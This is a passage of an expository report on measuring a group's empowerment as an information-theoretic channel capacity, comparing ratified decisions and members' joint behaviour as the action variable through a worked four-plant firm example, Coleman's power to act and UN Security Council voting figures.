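# What counts as a group's action when its empowerment is measured

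## Empowerment as a channel capacity, and why a group has no obvious input

In information theory and the study of artificial agents, empowerment measures, in bits, how much control an agent has over what it will later observe. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, which proposed treating action as a kind of signalling. The agent's actions are the messages sent, its later sensor readings are the messages received, and the world is the channel between them, which may garble some messages. An agent has more control when it can get more distinct messages through to its own future, and none when all its actions lead to the same reading.

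Most of the work since then has concerned single agents with real or simulated bodies, though the ambition was wider from the start. In the same year, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, motivated the idea partly by observing that humans and even states strive for money, power and control. But measuring the control of a state, a firm or a club is harder than measuring that of a simulated creature in a maze, because the calculation needs a list of the things the agent can do, and a group has no obvious list. For a firm, it might contain the board's resolutions, everything that every employee does in a working day, or whatever the chief executive signs. Each list permits a correct calculation, but the results can differ widely for the same firm on the same day, and there is no agreed rule for choosing a list.

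### Bits of control

Two variables go into the calculation. The action variable A is the one that the analyst treats as the freely chosen input. The sensor variable S is the output, the part of the later world in which effects count. Between them stands the channel, a table p(s | a) with the probability of each later reading s for each action a. Suppose the agent chooses its actions with frequencies p(a). The mutual information between A and S is then

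I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of action and reading, and p(s) is the overall frequency of reading s. The same quantity equals H(S) − H(S | A), where H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. An onlooker starts out uncertain about the reading, learns which action the agent took, and becomes less uncertain. Mutual information is the average size of the drop.

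This figure depends on the agent's habits. Someone who always presses the same button transmits nothing, however good the wiring. Channel capacity removes the dependence by taking the best case over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

Empowerment is this capacity for one particular channel, the channel from an agent's actions to its own later sensor readings. If the agent acts for n steps, the input is the whole sequence of n actions and the output is the reading after the last of them:

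E = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S after step n).

Take a panel with k buttons, each of which always lights its own lamp. The button pressed determines which lamp lights, so H(S | A) is zero and only H(S) matters. H(S) is largest when the agent uses all the buttons equally often, and then it equals log₂ k. Two buttons give 1 bit, four give 2 bits and eight give 3. Rewiring the four-button panel so that two buttons light the same lamp lowers the figure to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, because buttons with the same effect count as one. Klyubin and colleagues give the limiting case of an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result, which has no control at all. In *Empowerment – An Introduction*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive the general rule that, in a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach.

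Even occasional random errors lower the capacity considerably. If a switch sets a lamp as intended nine times in ten and does the opposite the tenth time, someone who knows the position of the switch still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp. The capacity is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, compared with one bit for a perfectly reliable switch.

### What an agent could do

Because capacity is a maximum over inputs, it measures what an agent could do, regardless of what the agent does. A person who never touches the panel has the same empowerment as one who plays with it all day. Salge and colleagues explicitly assume that the controller that picks the action is free, whatever strategy it actually follows. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) calls the maximising choice of inputs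 "a device for scoring the state" and denies that it models what the person will do.

The free-choice formula can credit a group with options it would never take. If a board has not voted to contract in forty years and its members would sooner resign, that option still counts toward its empowerment if the analyst lists it. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, computed from how the environment actually works, from subjective empowerment, computed from the agent's beliefs about how it works. It separates both from "true" empowerment, which is what the agent can actually do. A board that wrongly believes its subordinates carry out every order has more subjective than objective empowerment. Most people probably want to know a firm's or government's "true" empowerment, but the free-choice formula gives only its potential empowerment.

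The input must also be free in a causal sense. Mutual information is symmetric, so by itself it cannot distinguish control from coincidence. For example, two rival firms may both raise output in a boom though neither controls the other. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by intervention, so that p(s | a) is the probability of reading s when somebody sets the action to a, overriding whatever would normally have determined it. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, built a small simulated world to show how a modeller can get this wrong. An agent with a single available action correctly scores 0 bits at every horizon. An outside timetable, which runs regardless of the agent, scores 1 bit if the modeller enters it as the agent's choice and 0 bits if the modeller enters it as part of the environment. Groups have many such timetables. A subsidiary's resolutions may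 arrive ready-made from the parent company, and a ministry's budget may follow a treaty formula. If the modeller treats these decisions as free, the group will appear to have control that belongs to somebody else.

### What a body settles

For a robot, there is little question about what to use as the action variable A, because the robot's motors accept commands and those commands are its actions. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) describes the standard model as a loop in which the world sets the sensors, the sensors feed a memory, the memory selects an action, and the action and the world together produce the world's next state. In this model, embodiment consists of the links from world to sensors and from action to world, which both exist before anyone calculates empowerment. The distinction between action and world is less tidy for a person,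 but a person's nerves end in muscles, and few people would dispute that when someone knocks over a cup, the hand's movement is the action and the cup's fall is a consequence.

Writing about AI systems other than robots, Salge and colleagues said that empowerment needs a clear interface between agent and world, and that where no body provides one there has to be "some kind of substitute for embodiment". Finding that substitute is the main difficulty in measuring a group's empowerment. A firm, for example, has statutes, minutes, a payroll, people with signing authority and a fleet of lorries, but none of these does for the firm what muscles do for a person.

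The capacity formula does not determine which people count as a group. Salge and colleagues point out in a footnote that one can always write several actuators as a single variable, and Klyubin and colleagues had already let A stand for the combined state of some or all of an agent's actuators. So four managers who each choose high or low output become one variable with 2⁴ = 16 values, and the formula applies. It also applies to two of the four managers, or to all four together with an unrelated person in another country. Every grouping has a capacity, and no term in the formula depends on whether the grouping is a company, a conspiracy or a list of strangers. Combining actuators into one variable causes no problem for a robot, because its body already determines which actuators belong together.

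*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) stacks all the agents' actions into one long vector, because the physics of its simulations couples the agents, but it computes a separate empowerment for each agent and none for the group. Each agent's computation treats the other agents' actions as noise that reduces its capacity to influence its own future. Group patterns appear even though the scores behind them belong to single agents. Two agents joined by a tendon fall into a dominance hierarchy when one is stronger and cooperate when their strengths are close, and a simulated flock of 125 splits into two bands heading in opposite directions.

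Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by the capability to attain goals instead of by channel capacity. They rule out a separate group score by adopting the axiom that a population's aggregate power depends only on the power of the individuals in it. This position is coherent and suits someone concerned with individual people, but it is of little use for working out how much a particular cabinet can do.

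### Where to cut the chain

Between what the people in a group want and what happens in the world there are several stages, and any of them could supply the input. In a firm or a state they run roughly as follows:

members' wishes → votes → ratified decision → orders → members' acts → world

A ratified decision is an outcome that counts as the group's decision under its own procedure, such as a board resolution or a statute. Choosing an action variable means picking one point in the chain and treating whatever is there as the input.

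The calculation sets the input by intervention, so everything upstream of the cut drops out. If the cut falls at the ratified decision, it no longer matters that the majority was narrow, or that no majority could ever form for some items on the menu (the set of distinct decisions available). Everything downstream becomes part of the environment. The managers who carry out a decision have the same standing as the machines they run, and a manager who refuses an order is a source of noise that reduces the firm's control, indistinguishable from a faulty valve with the same failure rate. If the cut falls at the members' acts instead, the same refusal is one of the things the group can do.

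How much is lost between orders and acts is partly an empirical question. *The Transmission of Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires to study 215 departments. It found that control over outputs passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, while control over behaviour showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, which the study attributes to local conditions. These results describe the consistency of control between levels, not how often subordinates obey, so they don't give a compliance probability. They do suggest that a cut high up in the chain loses less if the sensor variable records output than if it records behaviour.

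### The data-processing inequality

A theorem governs the losses along such a chain. Suppose that a variable D affects S only by way of a variable M, so that anyone who knows M learns nothing more about S from being told D. The data-processing inequality then states that

I(D; S) ≤ I(M; S) and I(D; S) ≤ I(D; M).

No later stage can restore information that an earlier stage has lost. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which compares several measures of power, notes that empowerment obeys this data-processing inequality by construction. If the signal from the switch that works nine times in ten has to pass through a second relay of the same reliability, the lamp ends up as intended with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the capacity falls from 0.53 to 0.32 bits. An instruction that passes through a regional manager and then a plant manager can lose information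 in the same way.

Let D be the group's decision, M everything that the members do, and S the sensor variable. Any distribution over D produces some distribution over M, which a maximisation over M has already considered. The capacity of the decision therefore cannot exceed the members' coordinated capacity, which is the maximum when their choices may be correlated in any way. It can exceed their independent capacity, the maximum when they choose without any common signal, because a decision is itself a common signal. Suppose two people haul a cart that goes left if both pull left, right if both pull right, and lurches to one side at random if they disagree. A shouted order that both obey can transmit a full bit, whereas two people who choose separately can transmit at most half a bit.

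All of this assumes that a group's decision affects the world only through its members' acts, and that assumption can fail. A share price may move once a board publishes a resolution, before any employee has acted on it. Citizens may also adjust their plans after a parliament passes a statute but before any official enforces it. If the sensor variable includes the share price or the citizens' plans, the decision can affect it without going through the members' acts, and the bound no longer applies unless publishing the decision counts as a member's act.

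The same reasoning, applied to each link, shows that with a fixed sensor variable and no such bypass, the score can only stay the same or rise as the cut moves towards the world. It stays the same across a link that loses nothing. For example, if the directors can produce any decision on the menu by coordinating their votes, those votes have exactly the capacity of the decision. The score can rise where a link is noisy, or where the members could do more things than anyone can order them to do. Choosing the cut with the highest capacity is therefore a poor rule, because it always selects the last link. Taken to its end, the rule would make the sensor variable its own input, which gives a perfect score but leaves the group out of the calculation.

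The members' wishes come first in the chain, so their effect on events is the most tightly limited. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove such a limit for a single person. The information that a course of events reveals about the person's goal cannot exceed the information that flows from the person's actions into those events, which in turn cannot exceed the person's empowerment. This holds because a goal affects events only through the person's actions. In a group, votes, procedures and orders also stand between the goal and the acts, and each can lose some of the information about what the members wanted.

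### What comes before the choice of action

A cut in the chain has a definite capacity only once the analyst has also fixed the membership, the sensor variable, the time horizon and the behaviour of outsiders. For an agent with a body, most of these choices seem obvious.

Using members' acts as the input requires first deciding who the members are. A firm may run one plant with its own staff and another through a contractor. The contractor's conduct is part of the signal if the contractor counts as a member, and otherwise is noise or, at best, a reliable part of the environment. The same question arises for shareholders, agency workers and, for a state, resident non-citizens.

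Klyubin and colleagues illustrate the choice of sensor variable by asking whether turning a book's page with the left hand is a different action from turning it with the right. The two are the same if one looks only at which page is open afterwards, but different if one also counts the sensation of the moving hand. Klyubin and colleagues define what an agent does solely in terms of what the agent perceives, so a change in your brain that only a neurosurgeon could detect adds nothing to your empowerment. A group has neither senses nor muscles, so somebody has to choose its sensor variable from the accounts, the market share, the state of the factories and many other readings.

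The choice of sensor changes the measured empowerment. In a grid world where an agent can take five steps, Klyubin and colleagues found an empowerment of 5.93 bits everywhere, the logarithm of the 61 cells within reach. When they added a box that the agent could push and let the sensor register its position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box. When they kept the box in the world but removed it from the sensor, empowerment returned to 5.93 bits. A richer sensor is not always better, though. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct environments in which the interface with the highest capacity gives a person broad influence over details that don't matter to any goal the person might have.

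The horizon matters for a similar reason. On the open grid, the number of cells within reach after n steps is 2n² + 2n + 1, so empowerment is 2.32 bits for one step and 3.70 for two. Group decisions take effect slowly, and a measurement taken a week after a statute passes may show no effect. In a long window, however, the group can decide repeatedly. A board that chooses between two options every month has 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences in a year, and hence a ceiling of 12 bits before any noise. Scores for windows of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable. One must also specify whether later decisions may respond to earlier results. Salge and colleagues mostly treat sequences that the agent fixes in advance, while Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let each action depend on everything observed so far, which can never give a lower capacity. The version with feedback is the natural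 one for a board that decides more than once, because its directors read the quarterly figures.

Outsiders also affect the sensor variable, so the probabilities p(s | a) are undefined until we specify how those outsiders behave. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues hold the other agent's policy fixed and average over its actions. Heitzig and Potham do much the same for everyone except the person whose power they are measuring, and average over the goals the others might have. Shah and colleagues instead let all agents adjust until none could raise its own empowerment by changing alone. These conventions can give very different results for a firm with rivals. If competitors would respond to an expansion by cutting their prices, a calculation that assumes they will behave as they did last year may include control over the market that the firm would lose as soon as it tried to use it.

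### A firm with four plants

The cuts can be compared using an invented firm small enough to work out by hand. Its board chooses between two decisions, "expand" and "contract". The firm has four plants, and the manager of each sets output to high or low. "Expand" requires high output from every manager, and "contract" requires low. Compliance, the probability that a manager does what the decision requires, is 0.9. Managers comply independently of one another, and a manager who does not comply does the opposite. The sensor variable is the number of plants on high output at the end of the quarter, from 0 to 4.

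The other choices are as plain as possible. The members are the directors and the four managers. The board decides once, at the start of the quarter. Outsiders have no influence on the output settings. For the board's decision the channel is then a table of two columns:

| Plants on high output | Probability after "expand" | Probability after "contract" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6561 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.2916 | 0.0036 |
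| 2 | 0.0486 | 0.0486 |
| 1 | 0.0036 | 0.2916 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.6561 |

A count of four has probability 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 after "expand", when all four managers must comply, and 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 after "contract", when all four must defy the board. A count of two is equally likely after either decision, so it provides no information about which one the board took. The sensor variable has five values, so empowerment cannot exceed log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits, whatever is chosen as the input. If the sensor recorded which plants were on high output instead of how many, it would have sixteen values and the limit would be 4 bits. The least realistic assumption is that the managers act independently, since managers with a common grievance tend to refuse together.

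There are three main candidates for the firm's action variable, A. If A is the ratified decision, it has two values, and the unreliable managers are part of the channel. If A is the members' behaviour, it is the list of what every member does, treated as one joint action. The directors affect the count only through the managers, so this list reduces to sixteen combinations of output settings, and nothing counts as disobedience. If A is the output of a representative, meaning a person, office or system whose outputs the analyst takes as the group's acts, it might be the set of orders that a chief executive sends to the plants. These orders can be more varied than the board's two decisions without being better obeyed. The plants and the count are the same in every case, but empowerment is about 0.92 bits when A is the board's decision and the maximum of 2.32 bits when A is the managers' coordinated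 behaviour. When A is the chief executive's orders, the figure depends on which orders are available.

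## Taking ratified decisions as the action

When a firm builds a plant or breaks a contract, it acts through people who also do many things at work that nobody would attribute to the firm. A definition of the firm's action has to exclude those other things. One way is to follow the firm's own procedure and count as its action whatever its board, or whoever else its statutes empower, has resolved to do. The action variable A is then the ratified decision, and everything that happens afterwards belongs to the channel.

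### The case for going by the procedure

The philosopher Peter French developed this idea in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He asked whether a company can bear responsibility in addition to its managers, which he thought required the company itself to act intentionally. His answer rests on the "corporate internal decision structure", which consists of a chart of positions and lines of authority, and a set of rules, usually part of company policy, for recognising an outcome as the corporation's decision. French imagined executives of an oil company voting on whether to join a uranium cartel. Each may vote for private reasons, but French held that if the vote follows the structure and fits the company's policy, the same event can also be truly described as the company joining the cartel for its own reasons.

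Christian List and Philip Pettit reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Group Agency* (2011). They claim that an organised group can hold views that nobody could work out by polling its members on each question separately. A group that takes majority votes on connected questions may contradict itself, and to act consistently it must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. Which view it adopts depends on its procedure, so if List and Pettit are right, someone who looks only at the members will not find the group's position.

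This is a good argument for placing the cut at the decision, which also has practical merits. Requiring a decision procedure rules out arbitrary collections of people, since a list of strangers has a capacity but no procedure. Resolutions and statutes are also dated, written down and few in number. The variable keeps its meaning when the members change, since a board can replace all its directors over ten years and still choose between the same decisions.

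The main weakness is that a group may make decisions outside its official procedure. Directors may settle a question over dinner and ratify it the next morning, or never ratify it. *A Kantian Approach to Corporate Moral Agency* (Schäckermann, 2006) treats formal and informal decisions under French's structure separately, and anyone measuring a firm needs to do the same. If the analyst counts only decisions recorded in the minutes, a manager who bribes an official on his own initiative is part of the firm's environment, even where the law would attribute his conduct to the firm.

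### From statutes to a channel

To build the variable, an analyst first has to identify the deciding body. In a small company this is usually the board, though the shareholders' meeting may decide some matters and the board may have delegated others. In a state, several bodies often have to act together. A bill in the United States becomes law if both chambers of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or if two thirds of each chamber override the president's veto. The input is then the enacted statute rather than the vote of either chamber.

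The next step is to list the decisions the group could ratify. Duplicates do no harm, but it is less obvious whether the list should include "no decision". A board that adjourns without passing a resolution has ratified nothing, yet its failure to decide can have consequences as definite as those of a vote.

The last piece is the table p(s | d), which must show the effects of setting the decision d by intervention. Company records are a poor guide to these effects. Boards tend to vote for expansion when demand is rising, and their managers might have raised output then anyway, so simply comparing resolutions with results overstates the board's control.

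Managers may also obey a unanimous board more readily than a closely divided one. If they do, the size of the majority is part of the signal, and "expand, unanimously" and "expand, by one vote" need separate entries. The usual model gives each resolution a single compliance rate, whatever the majority.

### Where the 0.92 bits come from

For the firm with four plants and compliance of 0.9, the two-column table of the previous section is the whole channel. Its columns are mirror images of each other, so the best input is to take each decision half the time. An onlooker who has not seen the plants then has exactly 1 bit of uncertainty about the decision. The remaining uncertainty depends on the count:

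| Plants on high output | How often this happens | Chance that the less likely decision was taken | Uncertainty left, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 0 | 0.6562 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| 3 or 1 | 0.2952 | 0.0122 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.0486 | 0.5 | 1 |

Weighting each uncertainty by how often it occurs gives

0.6562 × 0.002 + 0.2952 × 0.095 + 0.0486 × 1 ≈ 0.078 bits.

The capacity is 1 − 0.078 ≈ 0.92 bits. More than half of the loss comes from the rare quarters in which exactly two plants are on high output and the onlooker can only guess the board's decision. With perfect compliance the count would always be 4 or 0 and the capacity would be 1 bit, the maximum when the board has only two decisions to choose from. Raising it further would require more possible decisions, so anyone who wants a higher score has a reason to add needless ones.

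A loss of 8% is small, considering how unreliable the managers are. A single plant with the same manager would give only 0.53 bits, like the faulty switch in the previous section. Four plants do better because they carry four separate copies of the same message, and it is unlikely that most of them are wrong. This depends on the managers failing independently. If all four instead obeyed together nine times in ten and defied the board together the tenth time, the count would always be 4 or 0 and would be wrong one time in ten, so the capacity would drop to 0.53 bits. Each manager would still comply 90% of the time, so a survey of individual compliance rates would not distinguish the two cases.

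The option of deciding nothing can matter more than discipline. Suppose two plants were on high output last quarter and every manager leaves the setting alone when there is no resolution. The count then stays at 2, which seldom happens after either resolution, so adding "no decision" to the board's options raises the capacity from 0.92 to 1.38 bits. If the managers instead set output at random when they hear nothing, the extra option adds only about 0.01 bits. The example firm's board must always choose one of its two resolutions, to keep the comparison between definitions simple.

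### One set of opinions, two decisions

So far the board's decision has been a single fact that an analyst can look up. But a body can have definite opinions and a fair procedure and still have no unique decision. Suppose that three directors agree the firm should expand if demand will hold and the bank will lend, and should otherwise contract. They disagree about the facts:

| | Will demand hold? | Will the bank lend? | Expand? |
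|---|---|---|---|
| First director | yes | yes | yes |
| Second director | yes | no | no |
| Third director | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The firm expands if the board votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results, but contracts if the board votes directly on the conclusion, even though every director is consistent and none has changed their mind. This discursive dilemma is List and Pettit's main reason for thinking that a group's views are not a simple sum of its members' views. They also proved that, on connected questions like these, no procedure, including majority voting, can accept every consistent combination of individual opinions, treat all voters alike, apply the same rule to every question and still guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers.

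With three directors and two premises, there are 4³ = 64 possible combinations of opinion. Voting on the premises leads to expansion in 16 of them and voting on the conclusion in 10, so the two methods disagree in 6 cases, or about 9%. The capacity is 0.92 bits under both methods, because the board can produce either resolution whichever one it uses. The dilemma therefore doesn't matter for measuring how much the board could do, but we have to choose a method to say what the firm decided this quarter, or whether it did what its directors thought best. French's recognition rules would help if they specified which vote is binding. Where the statutes leave this open, the chair of the meeting decides it by choosing how to put the question.

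### Whoever sets the agenda

The chair's influence grows when there are more than two options. For example, the board's three directors might choose between expanding output, holding it steady and contracting it. One director ranks the options in that order. Another ranks holding first, then contracting, then expanding, and the third ranks contracting first, then expanding, then holding. The majority preferences form a cycle, since two directors prefer expanding to holding, two prefer holding to contracting, and two prefer contracting to expanding.

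Now suppose the board votes between two of the options and then between the winner and the third, and the chair chooses which option to hold back for the second vote. If the directors vote honestly, that option always wins. A chair who knows the directors' rankings can therefore bring about any of the three decisions, and so has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of control over the outcome. Treating the decision as the board's free choice then credits the board with control that the chair holds. The chair loses much of this control if the directors anticipate the chair's tactic and vote strategically.

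An agenda can also leave options out. If the chair only puts forward motions to expand, the board can expand or leave things as they are, whatever else its statutes permit. The analyst therefore has to choose between the menu the rules allow and the menu that reaches a vote in practice, and for some bodies the two differ greatly. Gifkins (2021) describes the UN Security Council's formal rules as only a "skeleton" that reveals little about its day-to-day work. Hosli, Moody and colleagues (2011), in *Squaring the Circle?*, note that "no" votes in the Council are rare, partly because members usually do not put a motion to the vote if it looks likely to fail. The permanent members do not control everything that comes forward, either. Helou and Hosli (2026) find that elected members gain influence by co-sponsoring resolutions and forming coalitions. A menu taken from the UN Charter would include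 many resolutions that no member could bring to a vote.

### How hard it is to agree

Even with a fixed menu and an honest chair, the 0.92 bits do not depend on how hard it is for the board to reach a decision. Suppose three directors vote on a motion to expand, and the firm contracts if the motion fails. Of the 2³ = 8 possible combinations of votes, four pass the motion under majority rule and only one does under unanimity. Both outcomes are possible under either rule, so the capacity from the votes to the outcome is 1 bit in both cases. This holds even if the directors cannot coordinate. If each votes yes independently with probability 0.79, a motion that needs unanimity passes half the time, and the outcome still carries 1 bit. Capacity is calculated using whichever voting habits give the highest value.

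Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, proposed a measure that does separate the two rules. Coleman was a sociologist, and his power of a collectivity to act is the share of all possible voting patterns that pass a motion. For n voters, of whose 2ⁿ patterns w pass it, the measure is

A_C = w / 2ⁿ,

with the subscript to distinguish it from the action variable. Three voters have a power to act of 4/8 = 1/2 under majority rule and 1/8 under unanimity. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) describes it as the usual measure of how easily a body reaches decisions.

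Counting every pattern of votes equally is equivalent to having each member vote by tossing a fair coin. *The use of Coleman's power indices* (Leech, 2002) stresses that this is a method of analysis, not a claim about how people vote. It reflects each member's right to vote either way. Coleman's purpose was also close to this report's. The best-known rival to his indices, the Shapley–Shubik index, comes from game theory and treats power as a member's expected share of a prize. As *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) recounts, Coleman objected that most collective decisions commit the whole group to an action rather than divide a prize, and the question is who controls that action.

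The same coin tosses also show what the voting rule does to information. A motion that passes with probability 1/2 has an outcome worth 1 bit. If it passes with probability 1/8, the outcome is worth only

−(1/8) log₂ (1/8) − (7/8) log₂ (7/8) ≈ 0.54 bits,

because an onlooker who always bets on failure is usually right. The difference carries through to the plants. With compliance at 0.9, the number of plants on high output carries 0.92 bits about the decision if the directors use majority rule, and 0.50 bits if they need unanimity to expand.

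However, a high power to act does not necessarily mean a high degree of control. Leech discusses Coleman's example of a fire alarm that any one member can raise. With three members, seven of the eight patterns sound the alarm, so the power to act is 7/8. But the outcome again carries only 0.54 bits, because only one pattern keeps the alarm silent, just as only one lets a unanimous board expand. Coleman's measure shows how easily a group acts, whereas the information in the outcome is highest when acting and not acting are equally easy.

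Coleman applied his measure to two real institutions. For the United States, he derived expressions for its power to enact legislation and put the contribution of the veto override at "probably .066 of the total". If each legislator voted by coin toss, two thirds of both the 435 representatives and the 100 senators would agree less than once in a trillion votes, which is too rare to account for that figure. The estimate must therefore rest on some other assumption about how legislators vote.

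His other case was the Security Council, which he found nearly immobilised from the start and weaker still after its enlargement. The share of voting patterns that pass a resolution supports both claims. Until 1965 the Council had eleven members, and a resolution needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. At least two of the six elected members therefore had to vote yes, which happens in 64 − 1 − 6 = 57 of their 64 voting patterns. The whole Council had 2¹¹ = 2,048 patterns, so the share that passed a resolution was 57/2,048, or 0.028. Since then the Council has had fifteen members and required nine votes. Felsenthal and Machover (2014), in *Voting power in the UN Security Council*, count 848 winning patterns out of 32,768, or 0.026. They also report that Coleman miscalculated the Council's power to act in the 1971 version of his paper, though the decline he described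 is real.

Those figures follow the wording of the Charter, under which an abstention by a permanent member would block a resolution, though in practice it does not. When Felsenthal and Machover let each permanent member vote yes, vote no or abstain with equal probability, the Council's power to act rises to 0.04. They admit that the equal probabilities are debatable, but some allowance for abstention is necessary. In an earlier paper, *Models and reality* (2002), they complained that the literature on voting power misdescribes both the Security Council and the US legislature by leaving out abstention.

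The next table adds the UN Security Council's procedural votes, which need nine yes votes and cannot be vetoed, and votes in the Council of the European Union. For the latter, *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) puts the figure at 13.2% under the current qualified-majority rule.

| Body and rule | Power to act | Information in the outcome, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Three voters, majority | 0.500 | 1.00 |
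| Three voters, unanimity | 0.125 | 0.54 |
| Three voters, any one is enough | 0.875 | 0.54 |
| Council of the European Union | 0.132 | 0.56 |
| Security Council, procedural votes | 0.304 | 0.89 |
| Security Council, 1945–65, as the Charter was worded | 0.028 | 0.18 |
| Security Council since 1965, as the Charter is worded | 0.026 | 0.17 |
| Security Council since 1965, abstention not a veto | 0.040 | 0.24 |

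In every row, the choice between acting and not acting has a capacity of 1 bit, as long as somebody reliably carries out the result. The veto accounts for most of the Security Council's low power to act, which would be about 0.30 for the same fifteen members without it. The Council's low figure does not imply that 97% of its draft resolutions fail, because real votes are not coin tosses and members withdraw hopeless drafts beforehand. Coleman wrote that his analysis provides no basis for predicting behaviour.

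Members sometimes accept such weakness on purpose. Leech says that the United States insisted on a veto over major decisions when the Allies designed the International Monetary Fund. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, objected that a high threshold would reduce America's power to pass measures as much as it increased America's power to block them. Leech finds that, under the 85% majority now required for special decisions, every measure of power for the Fund's five largest members is close to zero, except the American power to block. Yet if the members did agree, the Fund's decision could have large effects, and these would count in full toward its capacity.

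When only ratified decisions count as actions, capacity is misleading on its own, because a council that agrees once a decade can score as high as one that agrees every week. Someone who favours ratified decisions can reasonably reply that capacity is supposed to measure what a group could do once it has agreed, and that the difficulty of agreeing deserves a separate number.

### Orders that come out backwards

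The capacity also stays the same if the managers do the reverse of what the board decides. If compliance in the four-plant firm falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the two columns of the table swap, and most plants go to low output after "expand". An onlooker who knows the managers' habits can still infer the resolution from the count as well as before, so the capacity is again 0.92 bits. Compliance rates of 0.7 and 0.3 both give 0.38 bits. The capacity reaches zero only at 0.5, where the managers' behaviour doesn't depend on the resolution.

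A board whose staff reliably do the opposite of what it says may still be powerful, though this sounds absurd. If the board knows what its staff will do, it can order the opposite of what it wants, as a sailor pushes the tiller left to turn the boat right. But a board can control its staff this way only if several conditions hold.

The board has to know whether the managers tend to follow its orders or do the opposite. Suppose it thinks the managers are equally likely to be all loyal, with compliance 0.9, or all contrary, with compliance 0.1. Averaging over the two possibilities makes the columns for "expand" and "contract" identical, so the averaged channel has zero capacity. One or two quarters of results would usually reveal which kind of managers the firm has, provided the board looks at the results and the managers keep their habits while it learns.

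The managers also have to react to the wording of the resolution and not to the intention behind it. Managers who oppose expansion may see through a resolution to contract that the board passed in order to get expansion. If they always know what the board wants and do the opposite nine times in ten, whatever the resolution says, then changing the resolution changes nothing, and the capacity from resolution to plants is zero. But if the board has so far always resolved what it wanted, its records will look exactly like those of a firm whose managers reverse the resolutions themselves nine times in ten. An analyst who relies on the records will report 0.92 bits instead of zero.

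Finally, the directors have to be willing to pass the opposite of what they want, each voting against their own view and trusting the others to do the same. Shareholders and banks will also read the resolution, and may sell their shares or call in their loans before any plant changes its output. A parliament would find it even harder to encourage an industry by passing a law against it. Capacity is unaffected by these obstacles, but they would lower the board's score on a measure based on goals if that measure took account of what the directors know and are prepared to sign.

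## Taking members' behaviour as the action

A board's resolution affects a plant only if somebody acts on it, and the people meant to carry it out may ignore it or do the reverse. The odd results about contrary managers arose because the channel began before those people acted. The channel can instead begin with the joint behaviour of all the members as the action variable.

The main argument for taking members' behaviour as the group's action is that a group can affect events only through its members. What the members of a firm do, for example, is everything the firm contributes to events. By the data-processing inequality, the members' coordinated capacity is also an upper bound on what any resolution or order that works only through them can achieve.

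Taking members' behaviour as the action also handles some awkward cases. If directors settle a question over dinner and never minute it, what they and their staff do afterwards still counts as part of the firm's action. If a manager bribes an official on his own initiative, the bribe is part of the firm's action rather than its environment. The definition applies even to groups with no formal decision procedure, such as a crowd or a cartel with no written agreement.

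Many people can be treated mathematically as one agent. *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) draws one causal diagram for two agents who share an environment and another for a single agent with two separate actuators. After a few simplifications the two diagrams are identical, so any result about two people also holds for one robot with two arms. It remains an open question whether a group can use its members as a robot uses its arms.

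### Several senders and one receiver

The standard model for this situation in information theory is the multiple-access channel, in which several senders transmit at once to a single receiver, as mobile phones do to a mast. The channel is a table p(s | a₁, …, aₖ) giving the probability of each reading for each combination of the senders' inputs. In the firm with four plants, the senders are the managers, and the receiver is whoever counts the plants on high output.

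Independent and coordinated capacity differ only in the input distributions they allow. Without a common signal, the members' probabilities multiply:

C_ind = max over p(a₁) p(a₂) … p(aₖ) of I(A₁, …, Aₖ; S).

Coordinated capacity allows any joint distribution:

C_coord = max over p(a₁, …, aₖ) of I(A₁, …, Aₖ; S).

The second quantity can never be lower than the first, because it covers independent choices too. Capdepuy and colleagues call the two quantities total and joint capacity. *On the separation of correlation-assisted sum capacities of multiple access channels* (Seshadri, Leditzky and colleagues, 2022) calls them the sum capacity and the relaxed sum capacity.

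In the firm, the managers' settings fix the count exactly, so the information is simply the entropy of the count. Independent managers make the count as uncertain as they can when each acts as if tossing a fair coin. Coordinated managers can do better by making all five counts equally likely:

| Plants on high output | Independent managers | Coordinated managers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
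| 3 | 4/16 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 1/5 |
| 0 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| Capacity in bits | 2.03 | 2.32 |

The first figure comes from

2 × (1/16) × 4 + 2 × (4/16) × 2 + (6/16) × 1.415 ≈ 2.03,

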